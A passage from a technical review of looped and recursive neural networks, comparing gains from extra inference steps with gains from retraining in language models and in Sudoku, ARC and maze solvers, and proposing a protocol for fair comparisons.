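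The team then fitted one formula for the prediction error L to all the runs:

L = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

N_once is the number of parameters that run once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, r is the number of loops and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much repeating the block helps. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if φ were 0, the extra runs would add nothing.

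The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95% range of 0.41 to 0.53. A block that runs four times is therefore equivalent to 4^0.46, or about 1.9, separate blocks. One of the team's models has about 410 million parameters, roughly half of which run four times. Its effective size is 205 + 1.9 × 205, or about 595 million parameters, close to the 580 million the team calculates. Training it takes as much compute as training a dense model with a billion parameters.

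The paper summarises this as half a block per loop, which is right on average at four loops, but the gain per loop declines as loops are added. Two loops are worth 1.4 blocks, four are worth 1.9 and eight are worth 2.6, so the last four add only 0.7 of a block. The formula describes error on educational web text. On mathematics and simple reasoning tasks, the team found no consistent difference between looped and dense models. An experiment that Le and colleagues cite suggests that text prediction and mathematical performance can diverge. A 12-layer block run twice scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for 24 separate layers, but predicted ordinary text worse.

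Schwethelm and colleagues also used φ to examine two changes to the models, both of which reduced the error. The first computes the gradient through only the later half of the loops. This saves about 30% of the training compute, which can be used to train on more text, but φ fell from 0.45 to 0.38, so each loop contributed less. The second, hyperconnections, gives the loops two parallel streams of state, and it raised φ to 0.65. A training change can improve a looped model's score while making its loops less useful, and a test at one loop count would not show this.

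### Adding a loop to a finished model

Few groups can afford to pretrain a looped model, so many add the loop to an existing one. Sukthanker and Cameron's study tests whether that is worthwhile. For each looped model L they trained an unlooped twin U on the same batches, in the same order and for the same number of steps. L then has to pass two tests:

- gain at equal parameters = Acc(L) − Acc(U)
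- gain at equal compute = Acc(L) − the highest Acc(e) among unlooped evaluations e with cost(e) ≤ cost(L)

Acc is accuracy. Cost is the number of tokens read and written, multiplied by the arithmetic per token. The unlooped evaluations include the twin, run with answer-length limits from half to twice the normal limit. They also include a larger model where one is available. The second test is strict because the best unlooped option is chosen after the scores are known.

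They added loops to Qwen3.5 base models of three sizes while fine-tuning the models to reason.

| Model | Training with the loop | Unlooped twin | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 100M tokens | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4B | 100M tokens | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9B | 100M tokens | 86.5% | 85.9% |
| 4B | 400–464M tokens, harder tests added | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| 9B | 400–464M tokens, harder tests added | 67.6% | 66.3% |

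Only the smallest model gained, and it did so in all four training runs. The larger models did not fail because the tests were too easy. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the unlooped 9B model scored about 12 points higher than the 4B one, while the loop changed the 4B score by half a point or less. Sukthanker and Cameron also estimated how large a gain to expect. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of compute between the two sizes, a loop that costs 1.29 times as much should add

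(log 1.29 / log 2.25) × 7.9 ≈ 2.5 points

where 2.25 is the ratio of the models' sizes and 7.9 the gap in their scores. The measured effect was zero, with a margin of 1.1 points either way.

One of their recipes rewarded the 4B model whenever extra passes made the right answer more likely, to teach it to use its second pass. Applying this recipe after the model had learned to reason lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 51.0%, and each further pass lowered the score.

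### Finishing the answer

The gain at 0.8B is partly due to the looped model finishing more often. Small reasoning models often repeat themselves until they reach the token limit and never state an answer. To test for this, Sukthanker and Cameron used budget forcing, a rule that ends the reasoning 512 tokens before the limit so that the model has room to answer. It needs no training and no extra compute per token.

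| 0.8B model, two training runs | Unlooped | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| Budget forcing | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Budget forcing, three times the fine-tuning data | 60.1% | 64.1% |

Budget forcing improved the unlooped model by ten points, more than twice what the loop added, and used slightly less compute. Applying it only to the unlooped model would make the loop look useless, while omitting it from both would attribute to the loop an improvement that budget forcing could provide to either model.

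When both models got the rule, the looped model still led, but by less. At equal compute it scored 57.3% to the unlooped model's 54.8% over four training runs, and 64.1% to 60.2% with triple the fine-tuning data. The lead came from GSM8K, with none on MATH-500. In a single run with 1,024 tokens reserved for the answer instead of 512, the loop gave no reliable gain at the normal limit, but it did at larger ones. Tripling the fine-tuning data raised the unlooped model's accuracy by about six points, which for this model was more than the loop added, and the two gains added up.

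After the same fine-tuning, the dense 4B model scored 83% and the looped 0.8B model scored 48%. The 4B model took only 1.4 times as long per token but needs about five times the memory, so the loop makes sense mainly where memory is fixed, as on a phone.

### Loops without training

The least demanding option is to repeat a block of layers in a finished model, with no further training. Chen and colleagues did this for nine kinds of model and found that the best block to repeat is near the middle, at 45% to 60% of the depth. They also damp each repetition, as FPRM does. With such a loop, Sukthanker and Cameron's 8B model went from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, though neither gain is reliable. A dense 14B model took about 1.3 times as long as the looped 8B model and scored 80.2% on MATH-500.

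Choosing which block to loop by how well the model predicts held-out text can be misleading. One such search found a loop that reduced perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 17%. But finished models are overconfident, and softening the unlooped model's probabilities reduced perplexity by 27%. After accounting for this overconfidence, the chosen loop was 12% worse than no loop, and it cut MATH-500 accuracy from 68.2% to 59.2%.

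A small amount of training can also remove most of a loop's advantage. Before training, the 8B model scored 92.0% on GSM8K with another loop and 88.7% without it. After both versions trained on 33 million tokens, their scores were within a percentage point of each other. Both scores had risen, so training had fixed largely the same failures as the loop. The interaction between training and looping is negative here, but it was strongly positive in LoopLM, which learned its loop over hundreds of billions of tokens.

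### Billions of tokens, or fewer loops

Groups that converted existing models with far more training had better results. Marchenko and colleagues continued training the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 60 billion tokens with three loops, and evaluated it with two. Compared with the same model trained further without a loop, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 71.0% on GSM8K and from 51.1% to 53.3% on MATH. On a second mixture of 84 billion tokens, mostly web text, the gains stayed within about two points. Looping the model as it stood had made later loops worse than the first. One learned number w fixed this by mixing the original encoding e of the token back into the state h before each further loop:

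z = w · e + (1 − w) · h

The conversion keeps the model's size only roughly constant, because the looped model trains a separate output layer of 311 million parameters, while its twin reuses the input layer's weights for output. The extra layer doesn't explain the whole gain, since after one loop the same weights matched or trailed the twin on seven of nine tests. A dense Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained further on the same data, scored 82.9% on GSM8K and beat the looped model on every test, using about a quarter more compute per token.

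McLeish and colleagues converted three models of about a billion parameters into looped versions. They report that these beat the originals at mathematics for the same training compute, with fewer parameters because the conversion removes layers. From the 22-layer TinyLlama, they keep four layers at the start, eight in a repeated block and four at the end. They also increase the number of loops gradually during training, which reduces training compute. However, the comparison does not account for the compute needed to answer. At 32 loops, the average in much of their training, the converted TinyLlama runs 264 layers per token, twelve times as many as the original.

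In their own longer run, Sukthanker and Cameron continued pretraining the 0.8B and 4B models on up to 5.2 billion tokens, and the looped versions overtook their twins in prediction error after about half a billion. To match the looped 0.8B model, its twin would have needed 0.9 times as many tokens early in the run and 1.18 times as many at 5 billion. Training with the loop takes between 1.16 and 1.25 times as much compute per token, depending on how one counts, so at best the looped model needed about as much compute as its twin to reach the same error.

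Training from scratch gave the same ordering. A 113-million-parameter looped model reached a prediction error of 3.289, and its twin reached 3.308. But a dense model given the same training compute could train on more text, and it reached 3.250. A 16-layer dense model that matched the looped model's compute in both training and inference reached 3.268.

Looping only some tokens may be a better use of the compute. In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, You, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 1.7B Qwen3 model with loops in the style of Ouro and Huginn. Both designs gained more accuracy per doubling of compute than the dense model but scored lower at the same compute. The team found the reason by measuring each token. A second loop changed the prediction error by less than a thousandth for 52% of tokens and increased it for 22%. Marchenko and colleagues' results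 also suggest that many tokens don't need extra loops. When they used LoopLM's first loop to draft four tokens ahead for the full four-loop model to check, the full model accepted 3.1 of them on average.

TaH2, a model by You and colleagues, adds a small component that decides after each loop whether a token needs another. During training, the team runs one more loop on tokens that stopped, measures whether the prediction improved, and uses the result as the label for the decision. With at most two loops, TaH2 used about 1.2 times the dense model's compute per token. On AIME problems it scored 15.4%, against 12.0% for the dense model at the same total compute. It averaged 40.6% over ten tests, while a version that looped every token averaged 39.4% and used twice the dense model's compute per token.

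TaH2 also beat the dense models at 4B (49.6% to 46.4%) and 8B (58.5% to 56.1%), sizes at which Sukthanker and Cameron's fixed loops had stopped helping. The results are compatible because the studies differed in training and comparison. You et al. trained on two tokens per parameter, or about 8 billion tokens for the 4B model, nearly twenty times as many as Sukthanker and Cameron used in their longest fine-tune. You et al. also compared the models at the larger sizes under the same limit on answer length, not at equal compute.

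### Refinement written out in tokens

Most reasoning models visibly refine their answers. They write out long chains of reasoning and, after reaching an answer, often go on to check it or try another method. Each further token uses compute at inference, while the weights stay the same. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked how much this reflection adds.

They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models, which had 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of 426 marks. Everything after the first possible answer counts as reflection.

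More than 90% of reflections did not change whether the answer was correct, usually because they restated it. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Models trained on reflection do better, which is odd if reflection rarely corrects anything. Kang and colleagues built six training sets from solutions by stronger models, cutting each solution off after its first stated answer in one set, its second in the next, and so on up to its sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with six answers per solution covered only half as many problems as the set with one. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on each set.

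The models trained on six answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on one. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from a more accurate first answer and 0.3 from the reflection after it, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, raising first-answer accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 points and the gain from reflection by 0.1 and 0.3.

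When the share of training solutions that fixed a mistake rose from 0% to 100%, the models' chance of correcting a wrong answer stayed at about 4% to 6%. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflection shows the model several ways to solve the same problem, which improves its first attempt, but they did not test this directly.

### How close is this to the HRM result?

At first sight, the language models trained on reflection closely resemble HRM. Both improved mostly in their first answer, which accounted for about 93% of the gain in Kang and colleagues' models and more than three quarters of the gain in HRM. In both cases, practice at continuing from an existing answer seems to teach the model something that also helps it produce its first answer.

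The comparison fails in one important respect, because HRM gives its first answer after a sixteenth of its normal computation, while a reasoning model gives its first answer after writing half or more of its tokens, often thousands of them. Stopping a reasoning model at its first answer is therefore closer to stopping HRM at step 8 or later than at step 1. The finding concerns refinement after a complete answer and provides little evidence about the long computation before it, which seems to matter a great deal. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their two-loop programming model to write out its reasoning, its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, rose from 35.4% to 62.3%.

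The source of the training material also differs. HRM trains on its own unfinished states. Kang and colleagues' models were trained to imitate text from stronger models, so they may have learned better methods from that text rather than from practice at refining.

Reflection at inference also helps more than the small share of corrections suggests. When Kang and colleagues stopped an 8-billion-parameter model at its first detected answer, it wrote 30% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the 2025 AIME problems the loss was 5.8 points. Continuing past the first answer therefore repaired about a fifth of the failures, although the detector may sometimes have mistaken an intermediate result for an answer and stopped the model too early. A second small model that predicted which problems needed more reflection reduced the loss to 2.9 points and still saved a quarter of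 the tokens.

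## What does the gap say about where a model's limits lie?

When a recursive model gets a puzzle wrong, the cause may be too few steps, an unlucky starting state, poor training or too few parameters. The two routes to higher accuracy help separate these causes. If extra steps with the same weights lead to the right answer, those weights could already compute it. If retraining at the same size corrects the error, the model had enough parameters.

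The table lists these inferences and others that apply when neither route works. Two studies add examples missing from the earlier comparisons. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained language models, some with looped layers and others with separate layers. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a small looped Sudoku solver.

| What repairs the failures | Likely limit | Example |
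|---|---|---|
| More steps, same weights | Step budget | 512 steps instead of 16 repaired 69% of Attention-A's Sudoku failures |
| Fresh starts, same weights | Search | Illouz's retries raised TRM from 85.9% to 99.4% on Sudoku |
| Retraining at the same size, same data | Training | A longer gradient path raised TRM from 56.5% to 87.4% |
| More training examples | Data | Sapunov's model: 8% from 1,000 puzzles, 57% from 3.8 million |
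| A larger internal state | Working memory | Sapunov's model: 2.5% without memory tokens, 57.4% with eight |
| Only a larger model | Capacity | Factual questions: 6.7% with 4 looped layers, 11.2% with 24 separate ones |
| More information in the input | Missing information | TRM on ARC-AGI-1: 0% with a blank task identifier, 40% with the right one |

Gains from extra steps and fresh starts are the most direct evidence of where a model's limits lie, because the weights don't change. Luck can't explain these gains on Sudoku. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that the typical Sudoku-Extreme puzzle has about 56 blank cells, which leaves 9^56 ways to fill the grid. On a yes-or-no question, a random second guess is right half the time, so a gain from retries shows very little.

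A failure that one change fixes might also be fixed by another. The step budget was one limit on Attention-A for the puzzles that Krishna and colleagues saw it solve late, but if better weights could solve them within 16 steps, training was a limit too. A comparison can show where a limit lies only if one thing changes at a time, so the comparison between TRM and Shakhvalieva and colleagues' larger model can't be used for this.

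### Why a success proves more than a failure

Let C be the best accuracy that any weights could reach for a given architecture, parameter count and number of steps. Each training run finds one set of weights w, and

A(w, D) ≤ C

TRM scores 87.4%, so C, the highest accuracy a model of its size can reach, must be at least 87.4%. The 56.5% that Jolicoeur-Martineau got with a shorter gradient path was therefore not a limit of size. That result alone would have shown only that C is at least 56.5%. Proving that a model is too small requires an upper bound on C, which failed training runs can't provide, however many there are.

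Sapunov's solver shows that a model can score poorly because of how its training starts, even when it is large enough to do much better. The solver has 3.2 million parameters and applies a single transformer layer up to 18 times. After each step, a small gate gives every position a probability of stopping. The usual starting value makes that probability about 0.5, so early in training positions stop after two steps, and most runs never learned to use many more. Only 4 of 13 runs got above 20% accuracy. Sapunov then set the gate's initial bias to −3, which lowers the probability to about 0.05, so that training starts with all 18 steps in use. With eight memory tokens, three seeds that had scored 7.3%, 3.3% and 4.1% then scored 56.6%, 57.7% and 57.9%, with no change in the model's size.

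Published designs can also fall short of their reported accuracy when other researchers retrain them. Glass and colleagues retrained three rival recursive models with the original code, on the standard 1,000 puzzles and within their own training budget. The best of the three peaked at 73.6%, although one of them, FPRM, has a published score of 94.2%. Glass and colleagues attribute the published results to more data or more compute.

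The same caution applies to very large models. Baek and colleagues conclude that single-pass models cannot solve Sudoku-Extreme whatever their capacity. They cite the failures of Wang and colleagues' ordinary network and of language models with up to 671 billion parameters, but those language models had not trained on these puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* reports a more relevant test, in which a language model with 0.8 billion parameters trained on 1,000 puzzles and then solved none of 256 new ones. However, that was a single run without shuffled copies of the puzzles, while TRM trains on 1,000 shuffled copies of each. Too little data could explain the failures of all the models that did train on the puzzles. Huang and colleagues' ordinary 42-layer network, which memorised its training puzzles, had enough capacity to store the solutions but had not learned a method for solving new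 puzzles.

### Gains that overlap and scores that run out of room

*Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) shows a clear case where the gains from extra steps and from retraining overlap. Its models fill in a Sudoku over several decoding steps and run a looped network at each one. With five decoding steps, a model trained with two loops produced valid grids 83.2% of the time. Running the same model with three loops raised this to 91.6%, a gain of 8.4 points. A model trained with three loops scored 92.4%, a gain of 9.2 points. Adding both gains to the baseline would give 100.8%, so they must overlap at least partly.

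The second gain includes most of the first, because the retrained model also runs the third loop. Retraining added only 0.8 points over the old model with the extra loop. With 500 sampled grids per setting, chance alone could produce that difference.

Answers to individual puzzles are enough to measure how much the two methods' fixes overlap. Suppose a baseline fails on 100 puzzles, of which extra steps fix 70 and retraining fixes 60. If neither method undoes the other's fixes, the two together fix between 70 and 100. If the fixes were independent, 12 puzzles (0.3 × 0.4 × 100) would remain unsolved. If many more than 12 remain, that suggests both methods tend to fix the same, easier puzzles.

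Scores near 100% cause a different problem, because they leave too few failures to rank two methods. On 1,000 puzzles, 99.4% means six failures and 99.7% means three. Very different models also reach this range. Illouz's retries used a TRM with 5 million parameters, while Salvatori and colleagues reached 99% with 16,000 by having their rule-based networks also rule out candidate digits as the run proceeds. Their kind of network can also run on larger problems than it trained on, such as 16×16 queens boards after training on 10×10 ones, whereas TRM's attention-free version has a fixed input size. A Sudoku score doesn't measure that difference. The 16,000-parameter result doesn't mean that a TRM could be that small, because the wiring of the rule-based networks supplies rules that TRM has to learn. A successful retraining shows only that the size is sufficient for the architecture that was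 retrained.

### What a small looped network can compute

Mathematics can settle some questions about capacity that training runs can't. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single transformer layer, run log₂ n times (rounded up), can combine n elements of any finite group, a set with an operation, such as the integers 0 to 6 under addition modulo 7. The grouping doesn't affect the result, so the layer can combine neighbours in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, which takes only four loops for sixteen elements. For sixteen numbers modulo 7, their formulas give a tiny layer, with 24 numbers per position and a hidden layer of 67 units.

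They also proved that one looped layer can reproduce any ordinary transformer with L layers, provided it is wide enough. The required width grows with R, the number of distinct layers in the original. If all the layers differ, the looped layer needs roughly as many hidden units as all the original layers together, so looping saves parameters only when the original repeats layers.

Trained models came close to what the theory allows. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, one layer scored 0.0% when used once and 99.6% when looped 12 times, while 12 separate layers scored 100%. On synthetic school-mathematics problems, one layer scored 24.5% when used once and 73.2% when looped eight times, the same as eight separate layers. Each model was trained with the number of loops it used at inference, so these gains reflect the combined effects of training and inference.

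The proofs use hand-picked weights, so they show that good weights exist but not whether training would find them. Le and colleagues also list several conditions on the proofs. For example, one construction for recognising regular languages (text patterns that a simple machine can check) needs more loops and higher numerical precision as the text gets longer, but a real model's precision is fixed.

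Upper bounds on what loops can do are harder to apply. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that a network looped r times can do no more than a circuit whose depth is proportional to r. If a problem needs a deeper circuit, no amount of training will let the network solve it in r loops, and a network of that size needs more steps. However, the bound describes how depth must grow as inputs get longer, so it doesn't show how many steps a 9×9 Sudoku needs.

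Language models' test scores reflect the difference between computing and storing. Saunshi and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens and tested them on factual questions without reference text and on simple reasoning tasks, such as following a chain of variable assignments.

| Language model | Factual questions | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 1.8% | 19.4% |
| 4 layers, looped 6 times | 6.7% | 56.9% |
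| 24 separate layers | 11.2% | 47.5% |

Looping the four-layer model more than made up for its missing layers on simple reasoning, but closed only about half of the gap on facts. The remaining gap is the best evidence here of a capacity limit, though training the four-layer model differently might still narrow it.

The 24-layer model had not reached the highest accuracy possible at its size. Saunshi and colleagues retrained it, with the same parameter count and compute per answer, using a penalty that pushes each group of four layers towards the same weights as the next group. Accuracy on mathematical word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, and on simple reasoning from 47.5% to 57.2%, with almost no change in how well the model predicted text. A penalty ten times weaker lowered the simple-reasoning score to 42.5%, so the gain depends on the penalty's strength.

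### More parameters without recursion

In *Think Before You Paint*, Skierś, Grzanka and colleagues (2026) compared a larger model, more steps and added recursion on the same task. Their Sudokus are images of handwritten digits, and the model has to draw the completed grid. An ordinary diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. The team trained versions with 20, 80 and 200 million parameters and ran each with increasing numbers of steps. On the hardest puzzles, all three stayed below 5% accuracy at every compute budget.

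The team's own model, PaTh, has about 10 million parameters and solved 71.2%. A small diffusion network draws the image. Before each drawing step, a recursive network modelled on TRM works on a hidden draft, which it can change freely because none of it is in the image yet. Giving an ordinary diffusion model TRM's architecture, without a separate drawing network, helped only slightly.

A score below 5% can hide differences just as a score near 100% can. The team counted the broken Sudoku rules in each model's predicted image. Both kinds of model started with about 27, but the diffusion model levelled off at 10.6 while PaTh got below 1.5. The diffusion model had therefore learned something about the rules, although almost none of its grids were right. The larger versions may also have improved in ways that exact accuracy doesn't measure.

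When Skierś and colleagues ran the trained PaTh with a single recursion, its accuracy fell to nearly zero, and they conclude that recursion produces the gain. But PaTh was trained with far more recursion, and models trained with a loss only at the end often fail when stopped far short of their training depth. A PaTh trained for one recursion might do better.

Size did help a little on another task, drawing scenes of up to ten objects that fit descriptions such as "left of" and "behind". Diffusion models with 101, 124 and 236 million parameters got 62.3%, 64.3% and 68.8% of the spatial relations right. A 102-million-parameter diffusion model with a 20-million-parameter recursive network got 89.4%.

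### Room to work

Extra steps can't help a model whose internal state is too small to hold what it needs to remember. Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, analyses loops that carry only a few slots of memory from one step to the next. With s slots of d numbers, each stored in p bits, the loop carries M = s × d × p bits. On a given puzzle it can therefore be in at most 2^M states, and after that many steps it must repeat one. Zhang proves the stronger result that such a loop can do no more than a computer with roughly M bits of working memory, plus a little for counting steps and tracking its place in the input.

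Zhang then trained small models to follow k chains of pointers at once through 16 cells, with 16 steps for each answer. Models with fewer slots than chains averaged 4.1% accuracy. A model with a state for every cell scored 99.9% on two or more chains. Some models with more than enough slots failed in certain training runs and succeeded in others.

Sapunov's memory tokens are a similar workspace. They are learned vectors, separate from the 81 Sudoku cells, that every cell can read from and write to through attention at each step. Sapunov trained models with different numbers of tokens on 3.83 million puzzles, using three seeds per token count and the corrected starting value for the gate.

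| Memory tokens | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| 8 | 56.6% | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| 16 | 57.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| 32 | 57.4% | 57.4% | 54.4% |
| 64 | 56.7% | 54.9% | 4.5% |

Eight memory tokens add about 4,000 parameters to a model of 3.2 million, so the extra parameters probably don't explain the jump from 2.5% to 57.4%. The amount of storage can't be the whole explanation either, because the state already holds 81 × 512 numbers without memory tokens, and eight tokens add only a tenth to that. The model may instead need storage that isn't tied to any one cell's answer. TRM has some of this, since it keeps a reasoning state separate from its answer and has 16 extra positions besides those for the cells.

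Sapunov claims only that memory tokens are necessary in this architecture. Even there, the evidence is a set of failed training runs, and models with eight tokens looked just as unpromising until the gate's starting value changed. Another change to the training setup might make the model work without tokens. Zhang also treats the study as only suggestive, because the model carries a state for every cell as well as the tokens.

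Memory can partly replace steps. When Sapunov added a small penalty for each step, models with 8, 16 and 32 memory tokens stopped after an average of 11.6, 11.5 and 10.3 steps, all with accuracy between 56.9% and 58.0%. The extra memory saved no compute, because each step processed more tokens. The comparison used one seed.

Sapunov then ran a model trained with this penalty for more than the 18 steps used in training. Accuracy rose from 52% at step 18 to 66% at step 36, twice the training depth, then fell to 64% by step 63. Other models gained four to six points and levelled off by step 28. The 14-point gain probably overstates the benefit, because the same recipe scored between 55.9% and 58.0% in the normal evaluation, which blends the states from all steps. Compared with those scores, the gain is eight to ten points. A model stuck in the early-stopping trap gained nothing from extra steps.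 The step budget also became a limit once the state and the training were adequate.

### Too little data for a larger model

When Sapunov trained the same design on only 1,000 puzzles, each with 1,000 shuffled copies, it solved every training puzzle but only 8.1% of new ones. TRM solved 87.4% of new puzzles after training on the same amount of data, so the number of examples a model needs also depends on its design. Comparing training and test accuracy helps to identify the limit. If a model does badly on both training and new puzzles, the cause could be too little capacity or a failed training run. If it does badly only on new puzzles, more capacity is unlikely to help. When Jolicoeur-Martineau added many parameters to TRM by using a mixture of experts, a set of alternative subnetworks, accuracy on new puzzles fell sharply.

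In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained ordinary language models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words. Larger models always fitted the training text better, but when there was little text, scores on some language tests eventually stopped rising with size or fell. Grammar scores levelled off early, while scores on the properties of everyday things kept rising, probably because those questions depend on stored knowledge.

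Repeating a layer adds computation without adding weights that could memorise the text. The team trained models that repeat one layer and compared them with the best ordinary models. The table gives the average score on three tests, which cover grammar, properties of things and predicting the last word of a passage.

| Training text | Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | Ordinary | 28.7M | 45.07 |
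| 10 million words | 16 loops | 27.6M | 45.80 |
| 100 million words | Ordinary | 1.22B | 63.47 |
| 100 million words | 24 loops | 124M | 61.92 |
| 100 million words | 24 loops | 404M | 63.93 |

Looping raised the score by less than a point at both data sizes, whereas ten times as much text raised it by about 18 points, so data was clearly the main limit. Gülbahar and colleagues also trained ordinary models for more passes over the text to match the looped models' compute, but the ordinary models' scores fell. In a separate test, they trained and ran the smallest looped model with between 4 and 32 loops. Its score peaked at 16 loops and then declined slightly. They suggest that deeper loops are harder to train.

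### When the rule is missing

ARC tasks add a limit that neither compute nor parameters can remove. If two tasks use the same test grid but their rules give different answers, a model that receives only the grid has to give the same answer to both, so it must get at least one wrong.

TRM avoids this with a learned identifier for each task, and its accuracy falls to zero without the right one. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that much of the system's effective capacity lies in the table of identifiers rather than in the 7-million-parameter network, though they claim this only for the one set of weights they tested. A result in Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper also supports this view, since the kind of single-pass network that solved no Sudokus scored 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1, about half of HRM's 40.3%. Many ARC tasks therefore need little computation once a model has stored the rule.

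TRM does not read a task's example pairs along with the test grid. A model that did could use extra steps to work out the rule. Testing such a model at several inference depths would show whether the number of steps also limits accuracy on ARC, an effect that the missing examples may currently hide.

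## How should the two routes be compared fairly?

The accuracy of a recursive model depends on both its weights and its number of steps, so a score at one inference depth cannot show which route produced it. Glass and colleagues ran STRM, their single-state variant of TRM, at 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, but they report TRM's score only at 16. STRM beats TRM at 16 steps and improves with more. These results don't show whether extra steps help STRM more than they would help TRM, which is the interaction between model and step count. Running the saved TRM weights for more steps would have answered that without any more training.

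### A protocol

A researcher who wants to separate the two routes could proceed as follows.

1. Choose a baseline recipe and a changed recipe with the same parameter count. Before training, write down the inference depths, the compute allowed per answer and the one comparison that will settle the question. Illouz, for example, fixed budgets of 16 and 64 retries in advance.
2. Train each recipe with several random seeds and save the weights at regular intervals.
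3. Set some puzzles aside for choosing settings and weights, and use the test puzzles only for the final scores.
4. Run every trained model once, to the greatest depth of interest, and store its answer and halting score after each step. A run to step 512 passes through every smaller depth, so the whole range takes no more compute than its deepest point.
5. Work out the gain from extra steps separately for each seed. The interaction is the average gain under the new recipe minus the average gain under the old one.
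6. Publish the full grid of recipes, seeds and depths, and plot accuracy against compute per answer. Include fresh attempts as well as longer runs, since they compete for the same compute.

Step 5 works because comparing scores from the same set of weights removes much of the random variation between training runs. STRM's two runs scored 90.3% and 92.1% at 16 steps, a difference of 1.8 points. At 64 steps they scored 96.2% and 97.3%, so the extra steps added 5.9 and 5.2 points, a difference of only 0.7.

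Unlike the gain from more refinement steps, the training gain compares different weights, so it includes variation between seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two recipes with n seeds each has a standard error of 2 × √(2/n). With three seeds per recipe that is 1.6 points, so even a 3-point gain would be less than two standard errors. TRM can vary far more than this. Glass and colleagues' two Sudoku runs ended nearly 15 points apart.

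A curve also shows differences you can't see from a single pair of scores. On Illouz's Sudokus, PTRM scored 98.1% with 100 noisy attempts, and GAR scored 98.3% with at most 16 retries. But PTRM used 100 standard passes per puzzle, while GAR used 1.7.

### What has to match

The table lists seven things a comparison should hold equal and, for each, a published case where it differed or changed the score. SFPRM is a later variant of FPRM, the fixed-point model.

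| Keep equal | Error otherwise | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Size looks like better training | Shakhvalieva and colleagues' final model: 13.6M against TRM's 7M |
| Data and augmentation | More examples look like a better method | SFPRM: 96.6% from 5,000 distinct Sudokus, 73.6% at best from 1,000 |
| Training compute | A longer run looks like a better method | URM on ARC: twice TRM's passes over the data |
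| Tuning effort | A neglected baseline looks weak | PTRM on PPBench: 2.7 points lower at its published noise level than at a retuned one |
| Stopping and voting rules | A decoding trick looks like a better model | Budget forcing: ten points for an unlooped 0.8B language model |
| Inference compute | Longer runs look like better weights | FPRM on Sudoku: 94.2% with about 100 times the usual computation |
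| Point in training | The date of the comparison picks the winner | TRM on Maze-Hard: 94.0% at one run's best point, 72.1% at its end |

Comparing a new model with a published score is risky because the two models may have been trained on different data. STRM reached 94.2% on Maze-Hard, against TRM's published 85.3%. The better data accounts for the whole difference, since TRM itself reached 94.5% when Glass and colleagues trained it on their corrected mazes.

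Glass and colleagues also tuned TRM thoroughly. They searched its settings and tried STRM's higher learning rate, which lowered its best Sudoku score from 88.3% to 87.5%. But they ran the three rival models, FPRM, SFPRM and RSM, with the settings their developers had chosen for more data or more compute. Some of STRM's lead over these models may therefore come from tuning, although another group that retrained FPRM on the same 1,000 puzzles also got well below its published score. Giving each method the same number of tuning runs would remove this doubt.

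The choice of stopping rule can affect a compute comparison more than the choice of method. Sghaier and colleagues found that when PTRM stopped sampling as soon as the halting head was confident in one attempt, it matched the accuracy of 100 attempts on their PPBench validation puzzles with about a twentieth of the compute. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same stopping rule, as Illouz did. On ARC, voting over altered copies adds about 11 points to TRM, so both models also need the same number of copies.

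### When in training to compare

*Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (Sirivella, Newaz and Melo, 2026) shows how much the last row of that table matters. The researchers adapted TRM to write short Python programs one token at a time and compared it with two ordinary transformers at nine points in training.

The recursive model applies a two-layer network ten times for each token, for a total of 20 layers of computation. The two controls are a two-layer model with the same number of parameters and a model with 20 separate layers, which has the same depth. Nearly all of the recursive model's 27.8 million parameters are in the table of token vectors, which is the same size in all three models. Outside that table, the recursive model and the two-layer control have 2.1 million parameters each, and the 20-layer control has 21 million.

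All three trained on the same 38,119 instruction-program pairs for 40 passes (epochs) through the data, with three seeds each. Sirivella and colleagues held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. If they had lowered it towards the end of training, as many recipes do, each snapshot would have come from a different stage of the schedule, and a model could have looked fully trained only because its updates had become tiny.

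On held-out programs, the recursive model had a lower prediction error than the 20-layer model very early in training. The 20-layer model had the lower error from epoch 8 through epoch 28. By epoch 40 the recursive model was ahead again, so a comparison at a single epoch could have favored either model.

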